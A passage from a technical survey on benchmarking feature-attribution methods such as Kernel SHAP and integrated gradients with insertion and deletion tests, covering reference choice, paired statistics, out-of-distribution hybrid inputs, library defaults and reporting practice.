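Kernel SHAP has the highest score in every column, and integrated gradients is never more than 2 GeV behind. The policy matters much more for the other methods. Input times gradient ranks fifth on insertion under the counterfactual policy but second under the average policy, and LIME's insertion score under the average policy is less than half its score under the one-to-one policy.

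The policy also changes how the two tests relate to each other. Hama and colleagues calculated the correlation between the insertion and deletion scores across the 2,000 targets:

| Policy | Kernel SHAP | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 0.820 | 0.799 |
| One-to-one | −0.276 | −0.297 |
| Average | 0.587 | 0.499 |

Under the counterfactual policy, a pair with a high insertion score usually has a high deletion score too. Under the one-to-one policy, such a pair tends to have a slightly lower deletion score. A likely reason is the distance between the paired points. A smooth model is close to linear between two nearby points, so interactions are small and the test behaves almost as it would for an additive model, where the two scores are equal and random orders score zero on average. The counterfactual results are close to this, with similar insertion and deletion scores,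 a high correlation between them, and random scores near zero. Random pairs are further apart, so interactions can be larger.

Under the average policy, the relation between the two scores depends strongly on whether the target's predicted mass is above or below the average point's. The overall correlation of 0.587 therefore combines two different patterns, so a tester using a fixed reference should plot the two groups separately.

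### Why the insertion scores are larger

Under the one-to-one policy, Kernel SHAP scores 30.392 on insertion but only 11.806 on deletion. Hama and colleagues attribute this gap to the range and skew of the predictions. A mass cannot be negative, and the network never predicted a negative one, so the deletion curve cannot fall below zero. If the predicted masses at the two ends of the straight line are 10 and 20 GeV, the deletion curve can be at most 15 GeV below the line on average. The insertion curve has no such limit above the line, and the predictions have a long tail of high values that it can reach.

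Suppose a model multiplies two positive features. Let the target be (1, 9) and the reference (9, 1), so that the output is 9 at both ends and the straight line between them is flat. Switching feature 2 first gives the insertion curve 9, 81, 9, with an ABC of 72, and the deletion curve 9, 1, 9, with an ABC′ of 8. This ranking is perfect on both tests, yet the insertion score is nine times the deletion score.

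The same model shows why random orders can score so far from zero. If the order is random, the insertion score is 72 half the time and −8 the other half, an average of 32. The deletion score averages −32. In the CERN data, random orders also have positive insertion scores and negative deletion scores, at 3.795 and −3.797 for one-to-one pairs and 4.242 and −4.323 for the average reference. The two scores in each pair nearly cancel when added, as the theorem on random orders requires.

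This chance level accounts for part of the gap between the two tests. Subtracting the random scores leaves Kernel SHAP with 26.6 for insertion and 15.6 for deletion on one-to-one pairs, so the gap shrinks from 18.6 to 11.0. With the average reference, the gap shrinks from 15.9 to 7.3. The plain gradient's insertion score of 1.707 for one-to-one pairs is positive but lower than the score of a random order, so the same correction makes it negative.

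If the output is always positive, scoring its logarithm can reduce the asymmetry. In the multiplication example, both scores become log 9, or about 2.2, and random orders average zero, because the model is additive on this scale. A real network would be only roughly additive. On the log scale, a feature's effect is the factor by which it multiplies the mass, rather than the number of GeV it adds, so the better scale depends on the use.

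### Methods that share the test's reference

Input times gradient doesn't use the test's reference, so its attributions are the same under both policies, but it scores 7.620 on insertion under the counterfactual policy and 21.610 under the average policy. Hama and colleagues suggest that not using the reference might explain its results under the average policy, but they don't go into detail.

The likely explanation is that this method assumes the average point as its reference. Hama and colleagues standardised every feature, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, and applied input times gradient to the standardised values. The average collision is then approximately the all-zero point, so under the average policy, input times gradient estimates the effect of the same change that the test makes. Under the counterfactual policy, the test moves the features to the values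 of a nearby collision, but input times gradient still estimates the effect of moving them to zero.

The scores for input times gradient therefore show that it suits one question and not the other, rather than whether it explains this network well or badly. Without standardisation, an all-zero collision would have no energy and no momentum, and the method would probably lose its advantage under the average policy.

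A shared reference does not guarantee a good score, though. Hama and colleagues gave LIME and DeepLIFT the same reference as Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients under every policy, but LIME's scores still dropped to 11.892 and 1.420 when the reference was the average point.

*Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) measures the advantage directly for images divided into 25 regions. It computes Shapley values with four ways of filling the missing regions: a mean colour, a colour from the image, a piece of another training image, and simple inpainting with cv2. It then scores each set of values with all four fillings, using the area between the insertion and deletion curves.

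Filling in regions the same way in the method and the test gave the best score in three of the four tests. In the fourth, which filled regions with colours from the image, Shapley values based on training images did better by only 0.0015. A mismatch lowered the score by at most about 0.07. In the test with cv2, Shapley values scored 0.47 when they matched and 0.40 in the worst mismatch, while layer-wise relevance propagation, the next best method, scored 0.35. Matching therefore raised the score by more than the gap between the worst Shapley values and the next method, but it did not change which method came first.

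Picard and colleagues' results for linear models show that a mismatch can matter even when there are no interactions at all. As described earlier, they prove that input times gradient gives the best order when the test sets features to zero, and the plain gradient when the test adds uniform noise. Two features are enough to see the conflict. Let the weights be 1 and 3 and the target (6, 1):

| Test | Average effect of feature 1 | Average effect of feature 2 | Larger change |
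|---|---|---|---|
| Set the feature to zero | −6 | −3 | feature 1 |
| Add noise between 0 and 1 | +0.5 | +1.5 | feature 2 |
| Replace the feature with noise between 0 and 1 | −5.5 | −1.5 | feature 1 |

The first two rows reproduce the conflict between the two propositions on a model simple enough to work out by hand. Input times gradient ranks feature 1 higher (6 versus 3), while the plain gradient ranks feature 2 higher (3 versus 1). Each ranking is right for only one of the two tests.

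The third row matters when applying the proposition to Picard and colleagues' noise experiments. They prove it for noise added to the original value, but in the experiments uniform noise replaces that value. The average effect of replacement is the weight times (0.5 − x), which neither the plain gradient nor input times gradient ranks correctly in general, so the proposition does not predict which method should do best in these experiments.

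### Whether rankings survive a change of reference

The linear examples show that changing the reference can reverse a ranking. The experiments give conflicting results on how often this happens with real networks.

Picard and colleagues scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet pictures with a ResNet50 classifier, using 11 references that included constant colours, two kinds of noise, shuffled pixels and pictures with scrambled frequencies. The deletion ranking of the methods changed greatly from one reference to another. The insertion ranking was much steadier, but they don't take this as a reason to trust it, because they found that most of the insertion score comes from images unlike the training data. With a vision transformer and nine references, the deletion ranking was just as unstable, and the insertion ranking was somewhat less steady than with ResNet50.

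A change of reference can also reverse a comparison of only three methods. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, ran a deletion test on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, where lower scores are better:

| Method | Replace with uniform noise | Replace with blur |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Plain gradient | 20.23 | 22.96 |
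| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

Changing the replacement moves layer-wise relevance propagation from last place to first. Both replacements are common in published work, so a researcher could report either one without raising suspicion. Wickstrøm and colleagues then searched 18 combinations of replacement, patch size and attribution scaling for settings that favoured a chosen method. On a set of chest X-rays, they could make any of the three methods come first.

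The ranking was also unstable on ImageNet, where the plain gradient scored best after all three searches but had the worst average rank over all combinations.

Blücher and colleagues propose an explanation and a remedy for the instability. They tested 40 settings, combining five fillings, four region sizes (from 25 to 5,000 regions per image) and two versions of ResNet50. Across these settings, they found 17 different rankings of six attribution methods and a random order on deletion, and 23 on insertion. In one example comparing three methods, integrated gradients came first on deletion and last on insertion when pieces of training images filled the gaps. These positions swapped when a diffusion model, a type of image generator, filled the gaps instead.

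Their explanation starts from the random order. Suppose the class probability averages R during a random deletion. This average always lies between 0 and 1, so the best deletion order can beat chance by at most R, and the best insertion order by at most 1 − R. If the filling quickly destroys the prediction, R is small and all methods get similar deletion scores, so slight differences decide how the methods rank. If the filling leaves the prediction largely intact, R is large and the insertion scores are similar instead.

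The data fit this account. Across the 40 settings, the spread between methods had a correlation with R of 0.88 on deletion and −0.92 on insertion. The choice of filling also affected R more than the model or the number or shape of the regions did.

Their remedy is the symmetric relevance gain (SRG), the area between the two curves. Taking the difference cancels R and gives more influence to whichever test separates the methods better. The number of different rankings fell to seven, and the remaining disagreements involved methods ranked next to each other or near the bottom. The scores also varied less across settings. For layer-wise relevance propagation, the variance was 0.0110 on deletion and 0.0128 on insertion, both measured from chance, but 0.0005 on SRG. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (2024) adopted SRG for this reason and used a single filling for all its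 comparisons.

Picard and colleagues repeated the SRG analysis with 10 references and 12 methods and found that the rankings still depended on the reference. They believe that Blücher and colleagues missed this because none of their fillings removed much information. That explanation is doubtful, since one of those fillings, pieces of other training images, made the network's confidence drop steeply. The choice of output may matter as much, because Blücher and colleagues measured class probabilities, while Picard and colleagues compute their scores from the raw class score, which has no upper or lower limit. The argument about R and 1 − R does not apply to an unlimited output, and references that change the raw score a lot can produce much larger differences than others.

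The experiments also differ in how many methods, references and feature sizes they cover:

| Experiment | Methods | References | Features | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picard and colleagues | 15 or more for deletion, 12 for SRG | 11 for deletion, 10 for SRG | Pixels | Large for deletion, smaller for insertion, still present for SRG |
| Blücher and colleagues | 6 and a random order | 5 | 25 to 5,000 regions | 17 deletion, 23 insertion and 7 SRG rankings in 40 settings |
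| Wickstrøm and colleagues | 3 | 3 | Groups of pixels | First place changes on some datasets |
| Møller and colleagues | 3 | 3 | Pixels | None |
| Hama and colleagues (CERN) | 6 and a random order | 3 policies | 16 columns | First place fixed, others move |

These results conflict less than they seem to. Møller and colleagues found that the ranking stayed the same, but they compared only three methods, and the leader was far ahead with two of the three references. Three methods can be ranked in only six orders, while 12 can be ranked in about 479 million. When more methods are compared, more of them have nearly equal scores, so a new reference can more easily make two of them swap ranks.

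Counting distinct rankings treats every such swap as a disagreement, however small the gap. Blücher and colleagues used 100 images, so some of their rankings may differ only because of sampling error. The evidence suggests that large gaps between methods often persist when the reference changes, particularly when the score combines insertion and deletion, while small gaps often don't. But a method whose built-in reference matches the test's can gain a large lead that disappears with a different reference.

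### Choosing and reporting a reference

The following procedure keeps the choice tied to the question and makes it possible for others to check the result.

1. **Write down the comparison.** State which output the explanation should contrast with the target's. For a buyer, this may be the price of a particular house. For someone checking what an image classifier relies on, it may be the output when the object is missing.
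2. **Choose the reference or policy before seeing any scores.** The search by Wickstrøm and colleagues shows how easily a later choice can favour one method. If several references suit the question, list them all in advance.
3. **Look at the reference itself.** Run the model on x′, count the features on which x and x′ differ, and check whether such a point could exist. Picard and colleagues fed eight common reference images to a ResNet50 and found that it assigned some of them to a class with high confidence. A reference like that is not neutral, even if it looks empty to a person.
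4. **Give every method the same reference if it accepts one.** Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement between methods is informative only when they share such settings. For input times gradient, report where zero lies after any rescaling of the features. For the plain gradient, say that it uses no reference.
5. **Score random orders under each policy.** The chance level in the CERN study changed with the policy, so a chance level from one policy is no use for the next.
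6. **Repeat the test with the other references on the list.** Report the insertion score, the deletion score and their sum for each. Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest averaging each method's rank over all settings, which makes it harder to pick a favourable one. They warn that this takes many more runs and that the result depends on which settings and methods go into the average. The average also hides cases like input times gradient, where the change from one reference to another is the main finding.
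7. **Describe the reference fully.** The checklist by Sarpong and Commey asks for the exact reference point, or for the distribution and number of samples if there are several. An ABC test also needs the strength of any blur, the random seed for any noise, the units in which the tester measured distance, and whether the score uses the raw output, a probability or a logarithm.

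## Comparing attribution methods over many inputs

One pair of points is not enough to judge an attribution method, so researchers run the test on many pairs and average the scores. The house-price experiment by Hama and colleagues is a useful example to follow in detail because it involves most of the choices a tester faces.

### The Bangalore experiment

The data describe houses in Bangalore using 38 features, most of them binary. Hama and colleagues held out 391 houses for testing and used each once as the target. They chose each reference using the three-part rule from the previous section, which picks a similar house with a very different predicted price.

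The comparison includes scores for six attribution methods and a random order. The table shows three of these seven rankings. The last column gives the insertion score converted into money.

| Method | ABC | ABC′ | ABC + ABC′ | ABC in rupees per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 0.628 | 0.423 | 1.051 | 165,000 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.572 | 0.422 | 0.994 | 151,000 |
| Plain gradient | −0.093 | −0.098 | −0.191 | −24,000 |

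One unit of output is ten million rupees, so Kernel SHAP's 0.628 is 6.28 million rupees, or about 165,000 for each of the 38 features.

Kernel SHAP performed best overall, with integrated gradients close behind. Hama and colleagues also tested DeepLIFT, LIME and input times gradient. The plain gradient did no better than guessing, since its sum was negative and random orders have an average sum of zero. This is not surprising, because the gradient ignores the direction in which a feature switches. It also gives nonzero values to features that the two houses share, and these take up places at the ends of the order even though switching them does nothing.

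### Why the differences are taken pair by pair

Kernel SHAP's lead on insertion is 0.057 (the rounded means in the table give 0.056). Each mean has a standard error of about 0.03. If the two methods had been tested on separate samples of houses, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.03² + 0.03²), or about 0.042, and a lead of 0.057 could easily be due to chance.

But both methods ran on the same 391 pairs. Some pairs offer a lot of room above the straight line and others hardly any, and this affects both methods alike. Three invented pairs show the effect:

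| Pair | Method A | Method B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 1.73 | 0.07 |
| Mean | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| Standard error | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.006 |

The scores vary enormously and the differences hardly at all. So the right calculation subtracts first and averages afterwards. With m pairs and $D_i$ the difference between the two methods' scores on pair i,

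$$\text{SE}(\bar D)=\frac{s_D}{\sqrt m},\qquad s_D^2=s_A^2+s_B^2-2\,\text{cov}(A,B),$$

where each s is a standard deviation over the pairs. For Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients on insertion, this gives 0.007. The lead is therefore about eight standard errors, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.043 to 0.071. Working backwards, the correlation between the two methods' scores must be about 0.97. An unpaired study would need some 14,000 houses per method to reach the same precision.

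A clear difference can still be small. The lead of 0.057 is 15,000 rupees per feature, about a tenth of either method's score. On deletion, the two means differ by 0.001, or less than 300 rupees per feature, which would be too small to matter even if it were statistically significant.

The standard error is calculated as if the 391 pairs were independent, but one unusually expensive house can be the reference for several targets. Resampling the reference houses, each with all of its targets, would account for this. The standard error also doesn't include variation from training the network. The methods might rank differently on a second network trained on the same data, and only repeating the experiment would show whether they do. Finally, seven rankings allow 21 comparisons, so at the usual 5% level about one of them would look significant by chance even if all seven were equally good.

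### The long tail

The standard errors imply that the insertion scores have a standard deviation of about 0.6, nearly as large as the mean. Hama and colleagues found that the distribution has a long tail, so a few houses strongly affect the average. If ten of the 391 pairs scored 5 each, they would account for a fifth of Kernel SHAP's mean.

A median, a trimmed mean, or the share of pairs on which one method beats the other shows whether a result depends on pairs with extreme scores. None of these should replace the mean altogether, because an explanation may matter most for those pairs.

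It is better to look at the curves themselves, as Hama and colleagues did for their outliers. For example, the insertion curves 0, 3, 3, 3, 0 and 0, 9, 0, 0, 0, each over four features, both score 9. The first curve rises when the first feature is inserted and falls when the last one is, while the second spikes at the first feature and drops back to 0 at the next. Such a spike may come from a strong interaction or from a hybrid house that makes no sense, and the average score doesn't distinguish between the two.

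### What the attributions cost

Hama and colleagues gave Kernel SHAP 120,000 samples per pair and integrated gradients 500 steps. Over 391 pairs, that is 47 million runs of the model against about 196,000 gradient calculations. Each gradient takes a backward pass as well as a forward one, so the difference in computation is smaller than the difference in counts, but it is still large. The test itself takes little computation in comparison, at 76 runs per pair for both curves, or about 30,000 in all.

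Exact Shapley values for a pair of houses that differ in d features require only 2ᵈ distinct hybrid points, because switching a feature the houses share changes nothing. A pair that differs in all 38 features would need 275 billion, but many pairs differ in fewer. With 12 differing features there are 4,096 hybrids, and with 16 there are 65,536. For pairs with up to 16 differing features, exact values take less computation than 120,000 samples, so it makes sense to drop the shared features before deciding whether to sample.

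Another option that takes few runs is to go through the features in one random order, then in reverse, and average each feature's two effects. According to the SHAP library's documentation, one such double pass gives exact Shapley values if the model has no interactions beyond pairs. Each feature in a pair comes after the other in one of the two passes, so each receives half of their interaction. With 38 features, a double pass takes 76 runs, so 120,000 runs are enough for more than 1,500 double passes.

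Other comparisons use far smaller budgets. In its image experiments, *Less is More* (2025) uses 1,000 forward passes for Kernel SHAP and 80 forward and backward passes for integrated gradients. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (2026) uses 64 samples for Kernel SHAP and 24 steps for integrated gradients. On a table with dozens of features, 64 samples are barely more than the number of coefficients Kernel SHAP must fit, so a poor score reflects the small budget as much as the Shapley value.

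Integrated gradients attributions should sum to f(x′) − f(x), and a noticeable gap means too few steps. For Kernel SHAP, doubling the number of samples or changing the random seed shows whether the score changes.

### Binary and categorical features

Integrated gradients needs the model's output at every point on the line between two houses, but the number of parking spaces must be a whole number. Hama and colleagues describe three ways to deal with this: casting, interpolating and jumping.

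Casting treats the 0 or 1 as an ordinary number and lets the network compute an output for the impossible values in between. This needs no extra work, but the attributions then depend on the model's outputs for inputs that no real house can have. Suppose one model returns x₁x₂ and another returns x₁²x₂. They agree on all binary inputs, returning 1 when both features are 1 and 0 otherwise. For the input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each feature 1/2 in the first model, but gives x₁ 2/3 and x₂ 1/3 in the second. Shapley values use only the binary inputs, so they give each feature 1/2 in both models.

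Interpolating ignores the network's own outputs between the corners and fills the space with weighted averages of its outputs at the corners:

$$g(t)=\sum_{S}\;\prod_{j\in S}t_j\prod_{j\notin S}(1-t_j)\;v(S).$$

This removes the problem, at a price. If every feature that differs is binary, integrated gradients on g weights the effect of adding feature j to the set S by

$$\int_0^1 t^{|S|}(1-t)^{n-|S|-1}\,dt=\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!},$$

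which is the weight in the Shapley formula. The result is the exact Shapley value, and computing it this way requires the same 2ᵈ outputs. The speed that made integrated gradients attractive is gone.

Jumping moves the continuous features gradually and switches each binary feature all at once, crediting it with the change in output at that moment. The path never passes through a fraction of a parking space, but a feature's attribution can depend on when it jumps. Suppose a parking space is worth 0.25 per square metre of floor area instead of a flat 25, and the floor area shrinks from 120 to 90 m² along the path. Parking gets 30 if it jumps at the start and 22.5 if it jumps at the end. With a dozen binary features, the attributions can also depend on the order of the jumps, so a tester would have to average over several jump times and orders.

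Categorical features with more than two values cause a different problem. Models often store a city as several columns, one per city, with a 1 in the column that applies. Switching those columns one at a time creates a house that is in two cities or in none. Adding up the columns' attributions and switching the columns together avoids this. Hameed, Sharpe and colleagues (2022) ran removal tests on five tabular datasets in *BASED-XAI* and also argue that how categorical variables are treated matters for both the explanation and the test.

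### Ties, step size and the output scale

A binary table produces many ties. If tied features each have the same value in both houses, their order doesn't affect the curve. Ties among features that differ between the houses need the random tie-breaks described earlier.

Switching several features per step saves model runs but hides ordering mistakes within each group. Suppose four independent features have effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1. In the best order, the curve is 0, 4, 7, 9, 10 and the ABC is 5. Swapping the first feature with the second and the third with the fourth lowers the ABC to 3. With two features per step, both orders give the curve 0, 7, 10 and an ABC of 2. Photographs have to be tested in blocks, but a table with 38 columns can be tested one feature at a time.

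Stopping early is also riskier in regression. The *Deletion* page in the documentation for Xplique, a library of explanation methods, suggests that perturbing only part of the input can make the score more relevant, because the order of unimportant features may not matter. In a signed ranking, however, the last features are not the unimportant ones. In the two-house example, stopping after age and parking would leave out floor area, which has the largest effect.

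For a classifier, the tester also has to choose between probabilities and raw scores, and the choice can change which order wins. Suppose one order passes through log-odds of 6 and 0 between the endpoints, and another passes through 2 and 2. The first wins on the log-odds scale, where the sums are 6 and 4, but the second wins on the probability scale, where the sums are 1.50 and 1.76. Xplique's *API* page reports that there is no consensus on which scale to use and that changing it affects the ranking of the best methods.

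### What current software computes

Software packages use the names "insertion" and "deletion" for several different calculations. These are the defaults in Quantus, Xplique, InterpretDL, PnPXAI's *Metrics* module and AttriBench.

| Library | Name of the test | Replacement | Steps | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantus | Pixel-Flipping | black | one feature at a time | softmax probability |
| Xplique | Deletion | zero | 10 | as the model returns it |
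| InterpretDL | Deletion, Insertion | grey | 20 | probability |
| PnPXAI | MoRF, LeRF, AbPC | set by a baseline function | 10 | softmax probability |
| AttriBench | Deletion, Insertion | chosen by the user | 100 | chosen by the user |

The softmax setting is unsuitable for regression. Softmax converts scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so a model with a single output always gets exactly 1, every curve is flat, and every ranking looks the same. PnPXAI's AbPC, a version of the ABPC score described earlier, also raises any gap below −1 to −1. This never affects probabilities, but with house prices in thousands of dollars, a gap of −125 would count as −1, making a terrible ranking look only slightly bad. Both settings can be changed.

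InterpretDL works only on images, and its code differs from the textbook test in ways that affect the score. For an ordinary heat map with several colour channels, it sums absolute values across them, so evidence against a class counts as relevant. It then replaces the pixels above each of a series of percentiles. The last percentile is the minimum, so pixels tied at the minimum never change. If 60% of a heat map is exactly zero, the final deletion image still shows 60% of the photograph. The insertion curve also omits the blank image it should start from.

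AttriBench runs either test in either direction, and its documentation notes the equivalence between them that Wang and Wang proved.

Xplique has a regression setting, which explains one output at a time. By default, it replaces features with zeros. A row of zeros is the average row if the features are standardised, but may be nonsensical if they are not. SHAP's notebook *Tabular Data Explanation Benchmarking* is closer to the signed curves used here. It evaluates explanations of a tree-based model of California house prices with tests called "keep positive" and "keep negative", which sort the features by signed attribution. The *Metrics* page of Captum, a widely used library for PyTorch models, lists only infidelity and sensitivity, with no insertion or deletion test.

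The scores documented for Quantus, Xplique, InterpretDL and PnPXAI don't subtract the straight line. Quantus returns the curve unless the user asks for an area, and the ABC is easy to compute from that curve, but the user should first check that the curve includes both endpoints. For tabular data, the seven-step procedure given earlier takes only a few lines of code and is probably safer than adapting an image library.

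### Recent tests on tables and regression models

Studies of tabular data have mostly used the same kind of test with a different score. The most similar study is *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026). It trains small neural networks on three regression datasets (bike rentals, California house prices and wine quality) and compares its own variant of integrated gradients with Kernel SHAP, LIME and five other methods on 1,000 test points. One of its four measures is a signed insertion test. The paper reports a 95% interval for each method's score, with half-widths between 0.021 and 0.040 for LIME. Intervals like these can overlap even when one method is clearly better on the same inputs, as in the Bangalore results, so the difference in scores between methods needs its own interval.

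Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, ran insertion and deletion tests on ten classification datasets, most of them tabular, replacing removed features with random noise. On insertion, SHAP and MAPLE (a method related to LIME) scored below a random feature order on average, which would not have been apparent without the random order as a baseline. The result is surprising for SHAP, and the insertion test alone is not enough to settle it.

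Li and Ting object to SHAP because it mixes values from different rows, which creates inputs unlike the data. Their method avoids this by never running the classifier on altered inputs. It ranks a feature highly if the target's value is common in the predicted class and rare in the others. But their test replaces values with noise, which also creates unusual inputs. The test can therefore evaluate a method that satisfies their definition of a valid explanation on inputs that violate that definition.

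*TabSHAP* (2026) explains a language model that receives each table row as text. Its deletion test removes features from the prompt one at a time, name and value together, and records the probability of the original prediction. On income and heart-disease data, the probability dropped sharply when the test followed TabSHAP's ranking. The paper compares this ranking with a random order and with Shapley values computed for XGBoost, a different model. Beating the XGBoost ranking is weak evidence for TabSHAP as a method, because a correct explanation of XGBoost may be wrong for the language model.

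*Interpretable by Design* replaces the area with a rank correlation between the number of features deleted and the change in the output. The correlation measures whether the output keeps moving in one direction, not how soon it moves. If every feature supports the prediction and the features don't interact, even the worst possible order gets a perfect correlation. The comparison is also not fully paired, because the main methods share 422 inputs from nine datasets, while one version of the paper's own method uses 281 inputs from eight.

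*AGOP-IxG* (2026), another tabular benchmark, ranks features by the absolute value of their attributions. Its rankings cannot be used directly in an ABC test, which requires the signs.

*Explanation methods for regression tasks*, a bachelor's thesis by Boers, measures the model's error instead of its output. An explanation counts as good if removing its top features makes the error grow quickly, so higher deletion scores and lower insertion scores are better, the reverse of the usual reading for images. For a network that predicts wine quality from 11 features, integrated gradients did best on deletion, though not significantly, and LIME did best on insertion. For a network that predicts people's ages from photographs, guided backpropagation (a gradient method that discards negative signals) did best on deletion, and LIME again did best on insertion.

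Using the error confuses whether the explanation is right with whether the model is right. Suppose the first house, for which the model predicts a price of 220, actually sold for 260. Switching its age raises the predicted price to 260, which matches the attribution of +40, but the error falls from 40 to zero, so the test would count a correct attribution as a failure. Boers saw something similar for one wine, where the error shrank as the most important features were removed.

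### What to report

Sarpong and Commey argue that an attribution means something only together with the choices behind it, such as the reference, the path and the meaning of an absent feature. A comparison adds choices of its own. Besides the scores and the details of the reference listed in the previous section, a reader needs to know:

- how many pairs the tester used, how many failed or dropped out, and whether every method ran on the same ones
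- the model, its accuracy on held-out data, and the unit of the output
- the number of samples or steps for each method, the running time, and the software version with any changed defaults
- how the attributions handle binary features, and which columns switch together
- the number of features per step, the rule for ties, and whether the ranking keeps the signs
- the exact formula for the score, including the endpoints and any division by n
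- the mean difference between methods on the same pairs, with its standard error and the share of pairs each method wins
- the distribution of the scores, with the curves for some typical pairs and for the most extreme ones

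## Hybrid inputs the model has never seen, and ways to avoid them

A tester who reports all of these choices may still have run the model on inputs that could not exist. Most points on a curve are mixtures of the target and the reference, and related features rarely switch together. In the CERN data, p_t² = p_x² + p_y², where p_t is a particle's momentum perpendicular to the beam and p_x and p_y are its two components. Suppose the components are 3 and 4 in the target, so p_t is 5, and 12 and 5 in the reference, so p_t is 13. Switching p_x alone gives 12, 4 and 5, a particle whose momentum is smaller than one of its components. The network returns a mass for all six hybrids of these three features, although none of them satisfies the equation.

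### A score above 150 GeV

The most extreme case in the CERN experiment is a pair of collisions matched at random. Its insertion score is above 150 GeV and its deletion score is near zero, although every real mass in the data lies between 2 and 110 GeV. If the published scores are averages per step, as seems likely, the network must have predicted more than 150 GeV somewhere along the insertion curve, because the straight line subtracted from the curve lies above zero. Hama and colleagues trace the score to the network's extraordinary response to artificial collisions on the path. On real collisions, the network is accurate overall and tends to underestimate the highest masses.

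Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients both identified the features that caused the jump, so their rankings were correct for the network. But the score mostly measures how the network reacts to impossible collisions, which is probably not what a physicist wants to know.

One such pair, counted once in each direction, adds only about 0.15 GeV to a mean of 30 GeV over 2,000 targets. Milder cases are more worrying because a score that impossible hybrids had raised from 30 to 60 would look like any other good result.

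### Where the area comes from

Picard and colleagues measured how much of the score comes from unfamiliar images. At each step of a test, they calculated the distance between the network's internal representation of the altered image and its nearest neighbour among ordinary images. A large distance means the image is out-of-distribution for this network. On average, 80% of the insertion area came from out-of-distribution images, while most of the deletion area came from images close to the training data.

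A good deletion order lowers the class score within a few steps, so nearly all of its area comes from photographs that are still almost intact. A good insertion order raises the score early and keeps it high through many incomplete pictures, so its area includes many strange images. Deletion still isn't safe, because the score may fall only because the image has become strange, and that fall adds no area that would reveal the problem.

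They also compared references by how far each one lowers the class scores and how far it moves the image from the training data. Among the usual references, those that remove more information, and so lower the scores more, also move the image further from the training data.

Their own reference, an image that brings the network's penultimate layer close to zero, does better on both. To keep it natural-looking, they fix the strength of each spatial frequency at the dataset's average and adjust only the phases. The better results follow partly from how the reference is defined, because zero activity in that layer leaves only constant terms in the class scores and also limits the distance to the nearest training image. The optimiser may also fail to find the best image, and every model needs its own reference, so scores for two models are no longer based on the same one.

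The same check is easy to run on a table. The tester can record the distance from each hybrid to the nearest real row and plot these distances below the curve. If the curve and the distances peak at the same point, the score needs closer examination.

### Is this a fault in the test?

One reply is that the test concerns what this model does, and the model gives an output for any input. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, accept part of this. They write that, for a single trained model, there is no ambiguity about why its confidence fell, because the drop followed from replacing the features. A model trained on inputs with replaced features would be a different model.

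They still object, because people expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned from data, and on unfamiliar inputs the output depends heavily on other things, such as the random starting weights. In their example, a classifier judges the sentiment of single words. Removing the word leaves only a placeholder that never appeared in training, so every attribution depends on an output that the training data did not shape.

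Suppose features 1 and 2 are equal in every real input. The linear models x₁ + x₂ and 11x₁ − 9x₂ then agree on all real data. Going from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the first model gives the curve 0, 1, 2 in either order, and both scores are zero. The second gives 0, 11, 2 for insertion and 0, −9, 2 for deletion, and both scores are 10. The attributions of 11 and −9 are correct, and so are the scores, but the two models differ only on inputs that never occur in real data. Which of the two models training produces may depend on the random seed.

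I don't think either side wins outright; it depends on the use.

A model's behavior on odd inputs matters to someone who expects it to receive mistyped forms or deliberate attacks once deployed, but not to a buyer asking why two houses have different prices. Retraining the network with several seeds and repeating the test helps show whether a score reflects the data or only the model's behavior on odd inputs. If the score changes a lot while the predictions on real data stay the same, it is weak evidence about the data.

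### Closer reference points

The simplest remedy is to choose a reference near the target. If the particle's components change from 3 and 4 to 3.1 and 4.1, switching p_x alone leaves p_t about 1% away from the value the equation requires. In the earlier example, p_t was 5 when the equation required 12.6. The counterfactual policy of Hama and colleagues picks a nearby reference for this reason.

Using a nearby reference works less well for binary features, such as an electron's charge, which cannot change by a small amount. Choosing the neighbour with the most different prediction also steers the test towards places where the model is steep, and the model may be wrong in some of those places. Even with nearby references, a few CERN pairs had very different insertion and deletion scores. The main drawback is that a nearby reference may not answer the user's question, which could be about a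 particular distant house.

### Larger patches

For images, the tester can replace larger pieces. Wang and Wang deleted random square patches from photographs, using six sizes from 1 to 32 pixels wide. As more of the picture was set to zero, the class probability fell faster with smaller patches. Wang and Wang attribute this difference almost entirely to how unfamiliar the images looked, because the patches were chosen at random. The probability fell more slowly when patches were blurred instead of zeroed, but blur also leaves some of the evidence in place. The gap between zeroing and blurring narrowed as the patches grew. Wang and Wang take this as a sign that large patches remove the evidence without making the picture too strange.

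Scattered removal could also cause a faster fall because it damages every object in the picture, while a large patch may miss the important one, but an experiment in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2026) counts against this explanation. They removed half of each bird photograph and trained a new classifier on the rest. It reached 71% accuracy when the missing half consisted of random pixels, but only 28% when it was a single rectangle. Scattered removal therefore leaves more usable information, so the faster fall without retraining must have another cause. Their rectangle was much larger than Wang and Wang's patches, so the comparison supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

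Wang and Wang's preference for LeRF over MoRF can be reconciled with Picard and colleagues' finding, even though LeRF removal is the insertion test run backwards. A strange image usually lowers the class score, which counts as success under MoRF and as failure under LeRF. An order can therefore gain from breaking the picture far more easily in a MoRF test than in a LeRF test, even if much of the LeRF area comes from strange images. LeRF lacks this protection in regression, where a strange hybrid can raise the output as easily as lower it.

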